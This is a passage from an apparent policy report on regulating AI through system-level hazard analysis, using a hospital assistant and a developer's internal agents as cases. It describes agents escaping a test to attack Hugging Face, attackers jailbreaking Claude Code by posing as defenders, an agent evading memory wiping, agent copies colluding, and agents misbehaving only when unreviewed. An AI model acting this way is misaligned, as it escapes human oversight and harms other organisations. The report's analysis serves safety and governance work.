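- notice before any change to the model, and prompt warning when another customer discovers a serious fault.

Each of these has a drawback. Some items on a list of known failures are also ways to attack the model, so the supplier would need to share those in confidence. Advance notice of changes would slow urgent repairs. A supplier that has just learned of a dangerous jailbreak should fix it the same day and tell its customers while it does so.

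When anyone can download a model's weights, there may be no one who can notify its operators, because the publisher doesn't know who is using it. One advantage for operators is that a downloaded copy doesn't change until they change it. But warnings about newly found faults would have to be public, so attackers could read them too.

### Review and investigation

An independent reviewer would check whether the analysis is good enough and whether the operator follows it. The Illinois text has useful rules on independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

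The developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired again. The FRONTIER bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the verifiers are. A stronger remedy would have the authority assign the auditor and pay from a common fund. In New York, large developers will share the running costs of the state's AI office, and the same mechanism could supply the money.

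The law would also need to provide for accident investigators. California's form for reporting a critical safety incident covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. This is enough to alert an official, but it doesn't oblige anyone to find out why the incident happened. Illinois and New York will publish yearly reports, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so it will be of limited use to an engineer who wants to avoid a particular mistake.

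After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited outside investigators but set the scope of their work. Under a hazard-based law, a public body would set the scope, order companies to preserve their records, and publish causes and recommendations. It should be separate from the regulator, whose own decisions may have contributed to an accident, as the FAA's did to the 737 MAX crashes. It should also investigate serious near misses. Lawmakers would face a hard choice over whether courts can use what staff tell investigators. Staff will speak more freely if courts can't, but victims would then lose evidence they might need to win compensation.

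### Four sample clauses

No legislature has considered the clauses in this table, and the 30-day period is a placeholder. The right-hand column gives the nearest rule in the state laws or the FRONTIER bill.

| Sample clause | Nearest rule in frontier laws |
|---|---|
| **Analysis.** An operator shall not use an AI system that poses a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury until it has filed a hazard analysis. The analysis shall list the hazards, name the role that holds each control and the feedback it receives, and state a constraint against each unsafe control action. | Large developers publish a framework on how they set capability thresholds and choose safeguards. Operators file nothing. |
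| **Supply.** A supplier shall give the operator of such a system the model's known failure types, test results and untested uses. It shall give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, or same-day notice if the change removes an urgent danger. | Developers publish intended uses, general restrictions and summaries of risk assessments, at the latest when they release a new or substantially modified model. |
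| **Change.** An operator shall review the analysis before it changes the model, the tools or data within the model's reach, the number of people who oversee the system, or the work each of them handles. | Developers review their frameworks yearly and publish material changes within 30 days. New York's disclosure statement needs renewal after a material change, but it covers ownership, addresses and contacts. |
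| **Stop.** An operator shall name a person on duty who may stop the system. That person shall stop the affected part if it leaves its operating envelope, or if nobody can establish that it is still inside, and shall restart it only after a review. | Frameworks describe how developers identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. |

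The analysis clause takes the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It leaves out the definition's requirements that the harm involve more than 50 victims and that the model cause it in one of three listed ways. Unlike SB 53, the clause would therefore cover the pharmacy chain whose hurried staff approve 60 fatal doses.

Such a law would also cover many other systems. A car dealer's scheduling assistant poses some risk of death if it puts off a brake repair, and a court would have to decide whether that risk is material. Regulators would need to publish examples of material risks, and the early ones would probably be contentious.

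The supply clause differs from current law mainly in who receives the information and when. The state laws allow a developer to publish its report at the moment of release, but a hospital that learns of a new version on the morning it arrives has no time to test it. The stop clause changes the default, because staff decide whether the system is still inside the conditions they wrote down rather than how serious a problem is. That is usually easier to decide in the middle of the night.

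### The hospital's medication assistant

At the imaginary hospital, where a language model drafts prescriptions for doctors to sign and pharmacists to review, management would file the hazard analysis. The maker of the ordering software would supply much of it, including an explanation of what the green tick does and doesn't check. The operating envelope might then limit the system to adult wards, the current version of the model, and at most 25 drafts an hour for each pharmacist, which is the present rate.

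Management now wants to extend the assistant to more wards, which would raise the review rate to 50 an hour. Under SB 53 it could do so without telling anyone. Under the change clause it would first have to review the analysis, which already lists a review rate that leaves pharmacists too little time as an unsafe control action. If management tested the new rate for a week with planted errors, it would see the pharmacists miss far more of them. It might then hire two more pharmacists, postpone the extension, or use the assistant on the new wards only for simple orders.

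The law would leave that choice to management. If management chose a slower expansion, some patients would wait longer for their medicines, and the hospital would have to show in its filing that it had weighed this. A flu outbreak might justify a faster rate, provided the exception had an end date and an extra safeguard.

The supply clause deals with the accident in which an updated model wrote the dosing interval in the wrong place. With 30 days' notice, the hospital could send test orders through the whole chain and find the fault before any patient received the medicine.

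Ten planted drafts a day add only 2.5 per cent to a workload of 400. The analysis itself takes longer and needs a pharmacist, a doctor, a nurse and somebody who understands the method, all of whom have other work. A large hospital group could spread this work over many sites, but each site would still have to check its own staffing and procedures.

### A developer's own agents

When an AI company runs its own agents on its own computers, it is the operator, integrator and supplier at once. No customer can demand a list of known failures, so the independent reviewer has to demand it. Someone outside the company also needs to correct its list of losses, because the company would probably include only losses to itself. A statutory list would have to include harm to other organisations' systems.

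The stop clause might have made a difference in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in its cybersecurity test, so the test's envelope would presumably have ruled out internet access and contact between agents. When on-call staff saw agents exchanging messages on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the clause would have required somebody to stop the run, whatever the messages meant. This is hindsight, and with a vaguer envelope staff would still have had to decide whether the messages were a reason to stop.

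A stop rule also has to be workable in normal operation. According to the sources that Carlucci and colleagues collected, OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced about 1,000 moderately serious escalations in five months, which is six or seven a day. If each one halted all the company's internal AI work, staff would soon find ways around the rule. The clause therefore applies only when there is a departure from the envelope, and it stops only the affected part.

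Three weaknesses that the four researchers found suggest what a developer should measure. Monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed agents' work after a session had ended, so a warning could arrive when the code was already in use. A developer could report how often this happens. Reviewers read an agent's explanation along with its code, and the explanation shapes what even careful reviewers look for. A developer could have some changes reviewed without the explanation and compare the results. Agents also write many of the tests and documents that later reviewers use as a standard, so an agent's habitual mistake can become part of the test meant to catch it. An auditor might ask what share of the safety-critical tests people wrote.

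### Three legal forms

The same duties could take effect through sector regulators, through a licence for operators, or through an amendment to the frontier laws.

| Legal form | Hospital's assistant | Developer's own agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by existing sector regulators | Covers the hospital and its software maker, if the health regulator's powers extend to staffing | Usually no sector regulator | Uneven powers, and many bodies examining the same model |
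| Licence for the operator | Hospital waits for approval before use | Developer waits for approval before use | Delay, and a very large number of applicants |
| Hazard-analysis duty in frontier laws | Covers the model's supplier only | Covers the developer directly | Misses most operators, and a federal law may override state versions |

Sector regulators are the natural choice for Bloomfield and Rushby's first message, because they know the setting. A health regulator, for example, has some idea of what a busy ward is like and can call in a kidney specialist. But sector regulators' powers differ, and often extend only to the maker of a device. Many general uses of AI have no regulator with safety expertise. Colorado tried a broader form of use-based regulation. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, contrasts SB 53 with Colorado's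 AI Act, which took a risk-based approach to both the development and the downstream deployment of high-risk systems in general.

A licence lets an official refuse permission before anyone is hurt, as Britain's offshore regulator can. New York's law has part of this structure, since it bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement records who owns the company and how to contact it. To turn this into a safety licence, legislators would have to add the hazard analysis and let the state's office refuse an inadequate one. Officials could manage this for a handful of developers, but if it applied to every hospital, bank and school with a risky use of AI, they would either fall years behind or approve applications without reading them.

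Amending the frontier laws would be the quickest way to require hazard analysis. SB 53 already defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and legislators could add a hazard analysis of internal use to the list of what a framework must contain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, so a change in those states would affect every large American developer. Illinois's auditors could check the analysis. The federal FRONTIER bill would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, which could also include a hazard analysis.

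Such an amendment would suit the developer's agents but do little for the hospital, apart from any information it might get from its supplier. The two cases therefore need different forms of regulation. Sector regulators should oversee operators in the fields they know, and frontier laws should cover developers' internal use and the information that suppliers owe their customers. The delays caused by licensing are justified only for the few systems that could cause the largest losses.

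The FRONTIER bill would complicate that division in the United States. It would override state rules on developers' transparency and audits, so a state could probably not add a hazard analysis to its own frontier law. It would not affect state rules for companies that deploy AI, people who use it, or the state's own purchasing. For example, a state could no longer order a supplier to announce changes to its model, but it could still tell its public hospitals not to buy from a supplier that refuses to.

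## Which dangers have to be controlled at the model itself?

A hospital that uses an AI model can analyse its own wards, software and staffing, but it can't stop a stranger from asking the same model for help with a weapon. People who favour rules on models start their argument with dangers like this, which no operator can control. Safety engineers accept more of that argument than readers might expect from their criticism of frontier AI laws.

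### Abilities that go wherever the model goes

Many safeguards that engineers recommend catch mistakes. A dose checker, for example, blocks an answer if the number in it is wrong. But when somebody asks a model how to make a weapon, the correct answer is the harmful one. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that harm may come from what a system can do even if the AI has not failed, and they mention weapons research, campaigns to influence elections and the search for security flaws.

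Developers already treat some models as if they might have such abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and nobody can safely test every step from getting advice to building a weapon.

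The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers got round the model's training partly by presenting the work as defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human attackers.

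A developer can also apply a safeguard to every customer at once. Suppose 10,000 companies sell products built on one model, and 99 per cent of them screen their users carefully. Somebody who wants help with a weapon can still go to one of the other 100. If the developer filters every request, or trains the model to refuse dangerous ones, the safeguard covers those 100 as well.

Most of this protection disappears when a developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* recounts two events in the summer of 2026 that show the difference. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the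 models from everyone. Within weeks Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released a model called Kimi K3 and published its weights, which no government can withdraw.

When a model's weights are public, Leveson's method leads to much the same conclusion as the case for rules on models. She tells analysts to draw the system boundary around whatever the designer can control. The developer controls almost nothing after publication, so the safety constraint has to apply to the decision to publish. That decision depends on what anyone could do with the model, which capability tests try to measure.

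Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, however, that a model can't cause harm by itself, because somebody has to want to cause it and have the materials. This is a good reason to have laboratory suppliers check their buyers as well, but a weaker reason to leave the model uncontrolled, because the developer can act on a known model, whereas nobody has a list of the people who might misuse it.

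### What a test before release can miss

A model's abilities can grow after its developer has finished testing it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and name three sources: more computing power while the model works on an answer, better software and tools around it, and restricted assets such as classified data. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, so their doubts about relying on model tests come from inside the industry that runs them.

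Extra computing power can let a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by producing between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much text. Tools can have a similar effect. Google's Big Sleep, a language model connected to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. The group that misused Claude Code relied on elaborate software it had built around the tool. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have.

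A developer can't try every combination of tools, data and computing power. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers estimate what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the absolute limit of its ability. They also want more monitoring after release, and rules for the systems, companies, agents and cloud services involved, in addition to rules for models.

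A commentary in Fortune (2026) goes further. It questions whether anybody could predict what a system will do with a tool that didn't exist when officials certified it, and recommends continuous evaluation in real use, similar to the rules for drivers and doctors. This would suit a model that the developer runs on its own computers, but a state can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded the way it can take away a dangerous driver's licence. Because a model may gain capabilities after release, a single test before release is less informative, and it is more important to leave a wide safety margin before publishing weights.

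### One flaw in a thousand systems

In late 2023 Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models, the general models that other companies build products on, from the binding rules of the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* objected that such a model is a "single failure point", whose flaws downstream companies could not trace or mitigate. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* compared regulating only the applications to inspecting a building's rooms while ignoring its overall design. Both organisations were campaigning and neither offered measurements, but engineers would recognise the problem they described as a common-cause failure.

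Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use a different model, and that each model has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault in a given year. On average ten hospitals a year have a fault, and the chance that more than 30 do is well below one in a million. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same model, the average is still ten a year, but there is now a 1 per cent chance each year that every hospital has the fault at once. Patients then can't go to the hospital in the next town, because it has the same problem. McDermid and colleagues similarly suggest that the booking systems for every kind of transport could go wrong in the same way at the same time. A shipping authority has neither the legal power nor the staff to prepare for that, which is why they also want a national AI regulator.

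A shared model also has an advantage, since the developer can repair a fault once for everybody, but operators can seldom find the fault themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that if training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, users will have little ability to detect it. They add that it makes little sense to rely on rules for users when the danger is that the model will blackmail or defraud those users.

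Rules that apply only to operators and product makers may even reduce safety. Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a co-author reached this result with a mathematical model of two companies, a developer and a firm that adapts the developer's AI for one market. Each company decides how much to invest in safety, knowing that the other's investment also protects the product. The co-author explains the result in Fast Company Middle East.

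For example, suppose that without regulation the developer contributes six units of safety and the other firm two, for a total of eight. A new law then requires the other firm to ensure its product reaches seven. The developer now expects the other firm to make up any shortfall, so it cuts its own contribution to three. The other firm raises its contribution to four and complies with the law, but the product's safety has fallen from eight units to seven.

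In the researchers' model, this can happen when the required level is no higher than the firms would have reached without a rule. Well-chosen requirements on both companies can make the product safer and, in some cases, leave both better off. The analysis doesn't measure the effects of any existing law, and the hospital in the previous section might well demand more from its supplier if the law held the hospital responsible. Still, the result is a reason to give duties to suppliers as well as operators, as the supply clause in that section would.

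### Harm before there is a product

Rules on use can't help when a model does harm before anybody outside the company uses it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, says there is already evidence that models used internally can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

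Carlucci and colleagues had already shown, in their analysis of a generic AI company, that analysts can treat a developer's own operations as the system. The company controls the network, the agents' permissions, the staff who watch the agents and the decision to stop, so it has better information and more control than almost any other operator of an AI system. Here the engineers don't have to choose between analysing a system and regulating a developer, because the developer runs the system.

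The analysis still needs evidence about the model. A test environment that contains one model may not contain its successor, and the company can only find out how strong the containment must be by measuring what the new model can do. Analysts could also include training in the control structure, treating rewards as commands and tests as feedback. When an OpenAI training run rewarded agents for probing where they had no reason to go, the reward was, in STPA's terms, an unsafe control action. Its effects remained in the model and appeared later during a different activity.

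However, feedback during training is poor. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to establish at this stage and may not be settled until training ends. A company may therefore have to decide how to contain a model whose abilities it can only estimate.

### Do the worst dangers distract from nearer ones?

Bloomfield and Rushby object that several regulatory groups concentrate on "existential" harms, such as AI systems taking over society. They consider these threats remote because they think present technology is a long way from real intelligence. They also expect the defences to lie outside the system, such as "coordinated destructive resistance", which presumably means people joining forces to destroy the machines. They write that even a small chance of such a disaster would call for massive assurance, yet regulators focus on trivial tests and protections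 inside the model.

The complaint about assurance is fair. Clean test results can't show that the chance of a catastrophe is tiny, for the reasons given earlier about counting trials. This is a reason not to rely on weak tests, but it doesn't follow that regulators should turn their attention away from the model.

Their October 2025 judgement about which dangers are near has held up only in part. They expected the urgent harms to come from AI only a little more powerful than that year's, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits that. But they expected such systems to do harm "acting together with humans", whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack another company. General intelligence may still be remote, as they say, but the case for model rules doesn't depend on it, because a model that can break into other organisations' computers is dangerous enough to justify them. California's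 definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention a takeover of society either.

Defences outside the model can replace those inside it more fully for some dangers than for others. In July, better isolation would probably have stopped the agents. Outside defences against a pathogen include vaccines and checks on laboratory orders, but these may come too late or miss somebody. Once a model's weights are published, outside defences are nearly the only ones left. This is why Goemans and colleagues, like Ball and Ramakrishnan, call for society to become more resilient, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

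The table sorts five dangers by the point at which someone can most reliably control them. It combines arguments from both sides, but neither side proposes it in this form.

| Danger | Best point to act | Who can act there | What others still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A downloaded model helps a stranger make a weapon | Decision to publish the weights | Developer | Suppliers of dangerous materials check buyers |
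| A customer uses a developer's online model to plan a cyberattack | Each request | Developer, through filters and trained refusals | Likely targets repair security flaws |
| A model's flaw spreads to every product built on it | Before each new version | Developer | Operators keep a fallback that doesn't use the same model |
| Agents escape from a test or a training run | Design of the isolation, and the decision to stop | Developer, as operator | Other organisations watch for intruders |
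| A pharmacist approves a wrong dose | Review of the draft | Hospital | Developer reports the errors it knows about |

### Joining the two levels

McDermid and colleagues would connect these duties in a modular safety case, in which the argument about a whole system depends on the developer's argument about the model. An optional module between the two covers a model trained or adapted for one purpose. The top-level argument is an ethical one about how the system's benefits and risks are distributed among different people.

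Habli and colleagues, a group at York that includes McDermid, develop the same structure under the name "BIG argument" (balanced, integrated and grounded). "Balanced" means weighing safety against values such as privacy, "integrated" means linking social and technical claims, and "grounded" means building on established safety practice. An arrangement would fail the ethical module if one group bore risk without benefiting, as Hugging Face did during OpenAI's test.

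One of their examples shows how a hazard on a ward can lead to a change in a model. Researchers had trained an AI to recommend doses of drugs for patients with sepsis, including vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in the vasopressor dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure, or an irregular heartbeat. The researchers counted how often each source of recommendations made such a change in the same 2,160 cases.

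| Source of the recommendation | Cases with a sudden large change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3 per cent |
| Original model | 756 | 35 per cent |
| Retrained model | 170 | 8 per cent |

Retraining the model with a penalty for large dose changes, and with information about how the dose was changing, reduced sudden changes by more than three-quarters, although the model still made them nearly three times as often as clinicians did. A general accuracy test might have missed the danger, because someone had to know which mistakes hurt patients, but the remedy was still to change the model's training. A hospital that buys access to a frontier model can't retrain it this way, so it would need either the supplier's help or an outside check on the dose.

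Safeguards in the system can also reduce how much engineers have to show about the model itself. In another of the group's examples, engineers may need less evidence about an AI that steers a drone if a monitor limits the changes of direction the AI can command.

Habli and colleagues say that context is crucial but that assurance about capabilities is also essential. Some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, cause concern in any setting, though they would not call these safe or unsafe in themselves. Developers should make sure, with high confidence, that a model doesn't behave in these ways, and others should assess the safety risk as soon as they know how people will use the model. This approach is consistent with Leveson's definition of safety and still gives the developer something to prove before release.

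The developer's module is the least worked out. Habli and colleagues adapt the proposal by Clymer's group, apply it to each dangerous ability in turn, and add that the developer must define which outcomes are unacceptable. They admit that nobody has yet independently scrutinized such arguments, and they call urgently for case studies. In their own example for this module, they report the results of official tests on one Anthropic model but do not trace what those results mean for a system that uses it.

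McDermid and colleagues propose that a red team write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, and that regulators read both. This would address Leveson's worry that people who write safety cases look only for favourable evidence.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company, not the model or its use, the main target of regulation. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. They think a model-based threshold, such as 10^26 training operations, is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, outdid many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count the computing power used for failed runs or to make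 synthetic training data.

Rules on models can miss dangers elsewhere in the company. A foreign state might steal the design of a powerful algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological threats working with a weaker model that has such knowledge.

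They are just as wary of rules on how AI is used. A 2025 Texas bill would have required impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. By their reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. A law requiring hazard analyses could create the same problem if its screening question were too broad.

Their reasoning about safety is close to the engineers'. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", and that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Under their approach, a developer would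 report new abilities and precautions at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Under ARI's blueprint, federal examiners would test each large developer's models and inspect its safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the biggest banks. Companies would also report every quarter on how far AI is automating their research. A proposal in Lawfare would instead create a self-regulatory body whose rules bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court.

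Company-level rules would suit the developer's own agents very well but would hardly suit the hospital. If dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, a spending threshold will miss those firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap and say they have no very good answer to it. The evidence that extra computing power can make up for a weaker model suggests that these abilities could spread fairly soon. A developer that spends far less than $1 billion might then publish weights that somebody else turns into a dangerous tool.

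A rule on publishing weights would therefore need its own trigger, based on what the model can do. The Center for Data Innovation recommends that Congress have a federal testing centre define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such triggers give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A law requiring outside testing before publication, for example by the UK AI Security Institute, would reduce that problem, because a developer could no longer escape the rule by not testing.

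## How reliable and workable is hazard analysis for AI?

Safety engineers are right that clean test results prove little about a deployed system, but their own methods have had little independent testing. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything older methods find and much more. If that were wrong, or if two teams using STPA regularly reached different conclusions about the same system, a law requiring hazard analyses would create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

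### How STPA compares with older methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart analysed the control software of three systems: a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. They found significantly more distinct safety requirements with STPA, but also took longer with it. They rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

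The students knew embedded software but had little or no experience of safety analysis, so the result applies mainly to beginners. Some of STPA's lead may come from the extra time. Counting requirements also gives "The doors must not open between stations" the same weight as a requirement that would never prevent an accident.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a study in which Leveson and her colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. They compared the results with those of ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's recommended process, which includes fault trees and FMEA. STPA identified hazards that the standard process left out, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. The study covers one example, and Leveson, who invented STPA, chose and analysed it.

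There is less evidence against HAZOP. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, calls STPA "arguably more effective" for systems with machine-learned parts than a rival approach built on HAZOP. That is an opinion, and the researchers who developed the rival approach evidently thought HAZOP was worth extending.

A fairer test would also penalise false alarms. McCormack and Read tested four whole-system methods this way, including STPA and FRAM, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. Four analysts each applied one method to an imaginary workplace where people do heavy or awkward physical work, and the researchers compared their findings with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest share of correct findings, the second-lowest rate of false alarms and the best combined score. But because each method had only one analyst, we can't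 tell whether the differences came from the methods or the analysts. The study did not include fault trees, FMEA or HAZOP, and its benchmark was another analysis, not a record of real accidents.

Together, these studies make it likely that STPA finds more than older methods where software and people interact. They don't show that it finds everything the older methods find, or that the extra findings would have prevented harm.

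### Google's pilot

Google has used STPA on its own software, to prevent outages rather than injuries. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a 2021 report by Falzone, a Google engineer, and John Thomas on a pilot there, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to the report, finding the defects at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents." If part-time meant half-time, the analysis took about five months of one person's work, which is a small effort to prevent four major incidents.

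However, Google was assessing itself, and Thomas wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson. The benefit is an estimate of what would have happened, which is easier to make once the incidents are known. Google also had no comparison group, such as two engineers who spent the same five months using a different method.

Google has since extended the work, and reported in 2024 that an analysis takes "engineer-weeks" and that its analyses of complex systems had found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. It illustrates the method with an outage from 2021. A program that trims unused computing quotas received a usage figure for one service that was far too low, so it scheduled a cut. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that staff could object, but they received no notice of it, and the service went down when it took effect. The wrong figure and the missing notice were both faults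 in feedback, which Google says its engineers understand less well than commands.

Google's continued spending on STPA probably means it finds the method useful, which is better evidence than the estimate of four incidents. But Google no longer uses the textbook version. In its podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google engineers describe adapting "the pure STPA approach" to make it more practical. Google's results may therefore not carry over to a hospital that follows the *Handbook*.

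### Two analysts, two control structures

Many people first object that the results depend on who does the analysis. Thomas (2012) acknowledged in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that STPA had no formal structure in its early years and that analysts applied it ad hoc. The *Handbook* later standardised the steps, but analysts still have to use their own judgement. Human factors researchers who tested STPA's consistency have found it only weak to moderate.

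Two analyses of AI agents show how much competent people can differ. Mylius, on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, studied an agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci and colleagues, studied an agent that writes code inside an AI company.

| | Mylius | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
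| People, teams and programs listed | 14, including several monitors and a human auditor | Three controllers and the company's code |
| Losses | 6 | 6 |
| Hazards | 18 | 8 |
| Main concern | Theft of the company's secrets | People losing control of the company's code and computers |

Part of the difference is deliberate, since Mylius wanted to examine one threat closely and Carlucci and colleagues kept their model simple. But some of it comes from how people apply the rules. One of Mylius's hazards is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. This names one part of the system, the agent, which the *Handbook* advises against. A team that starts from this hazard may never consider that an employee could email the same data.

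Even so, both lists include a shutdown that comes too late, the mistake OpenAI's staff made in the summer of 2026. The two analyses weren't fully independent, because Carlucci and colleagues had read Mylius's analysis.

Carlucci and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to make judgements auditable, not to remove them, so a reviewer who disagrees with the boundary can see where the analyst drew it. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a related method and found that individual participants did poorly against an expert analysis, but their combined results were significantly better. The objection therefore means more work but doesn't defeat the proposal, since a law could require two teams to analyse the most dangerous systems separately and then compare lists.

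### When to stop looking

A team doing hazard analysis has no rule for telling whether it has found everything. A Google presentation at SREcon (2025), a conference for engineers who keep online services running, described STPA's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". Carlucci and colleagues more cautiously call their own results exploratory, not exhaustive.

Two separate teams can at least estimate how much they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazardous scenarios and the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all the scenarios there are. That suggests a total of

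20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different scenarios between them, so about five are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The estimate is too low if both teams have the same blind spots, for example because neither includes a kidney specialist.

Mylius adds that an unstructured brainstorm is worse, because a reviewer can't check its coverage. With STPA, the reviewer can see whether the team considered each command and each way it could go wrong. Given the objection, a law can require a documented search by qualified people, but an official who accepts the filing shouldn't certify that no other hazards exist.

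### Whether the risk is acceptable

Because STPA gives no probabilities, an official who reads a finished analysis can't tell whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A fault tree can quantify risk when there is data, as it did for the imaginary hospital. Carlucci and colleagues considered a quantitative model for agents escaping control but rejected it because there is no accepted way to divide such an event into steps, catastrophic cases have never happened, and tests of how readily a model misbehaves are immature. They also declined to rank their hazards, because estimates from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding".

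Capability thresholds have the same gap, because no developer can say how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when a model crosses one. The gap is therefore no reason to prefer model tests to hazard analysis. It does mean that a hazard analysis can't set its own standard of acceptable risk. Legislators or regulators would have to set that standard, as aviation authorities do with their severity classes, and they would lack reliable figures for the rarest dangers.

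### Assistants with no fixed use

McDermid and colleagues observe that HAZOP, which looks for departures from the designers' intentions, works for conventional systems because they have a narrow scope and people can say what the intended behavior is. This is harder for a general assistant, which may help one employee write a speech and another plan the evacuation of a factory. STPA has a similar problem, because an analyst can list the situations in which approving a prescription is dangerous but cannot do the same for answering a question.

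In a workplace, the employer can largely decide what an AI assistant is used for. A hospital can fix its use by letting it draft orders and do nothing else. An employer that allows general use could at least forbid the uses that might kill somebody, or analyse only those. Such limits make the assistant less useful, but they are needed to say anything about its safety.

Nobody has that role at home. A woman who asks a chat assistant whether to stop taking her tablets has no pharmacist reviewing the answer and no manager who decided that she should ask. The developer could analyse the few things it controls, such as whether the app tells her to ring her doctor, but it can't analyse her household and millions of others. McDermid and colleagues would leave direct uses of general models to a national AI regulator. Hazard analysis of the whole system is therefore largely unworkable for open-ended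 personal use, and the protection has to come from the model and the service around it.

### Agents that work against the safeguards

An AI agent, unlike a worn valve, might behave well only while somebody is watching. Most safety methods don't account for this, which is partly why Carlucci and colleagues decided against using HAZOP.

STPA copes better because analysts using it assume the worst conditions and don't consider motives. Mylius treated his agent as untrustworthy from the start. He found that it could save notes in the company's files to get around the regular wiping of its memory. His control structure includes a second copy of the agent that checks the first one's work, and he considered both an audit that wrongly approves malicious code and collusion between the two copies.

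But an opponent adapts, and a diagram doesn't show how well a safeguard holds up when it does. Suppose a company reviews one session in ten, chosen at random, and an agent misbehaves in 20 sessions. If the agent doesn't know which sessions people will review, the chance that they catch it at least once is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

or 88 per cent. If it does know, and misbehaves only in the others, the chance is zero. The control structure is the same in both cases, with the same reviewers, the same feedback and the same rate of review.

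People and capable models therefore have to try to defeat the safeguards. The test needs the model itself, because an agent's abilities include how well it can tell that it is under review. This considerably narrows the engineers' claim. For an agent that may resist control, a hazard analysis can identify which safeguards to attack, but only an attack can provide evidence that they work.

### Updates and paperwork

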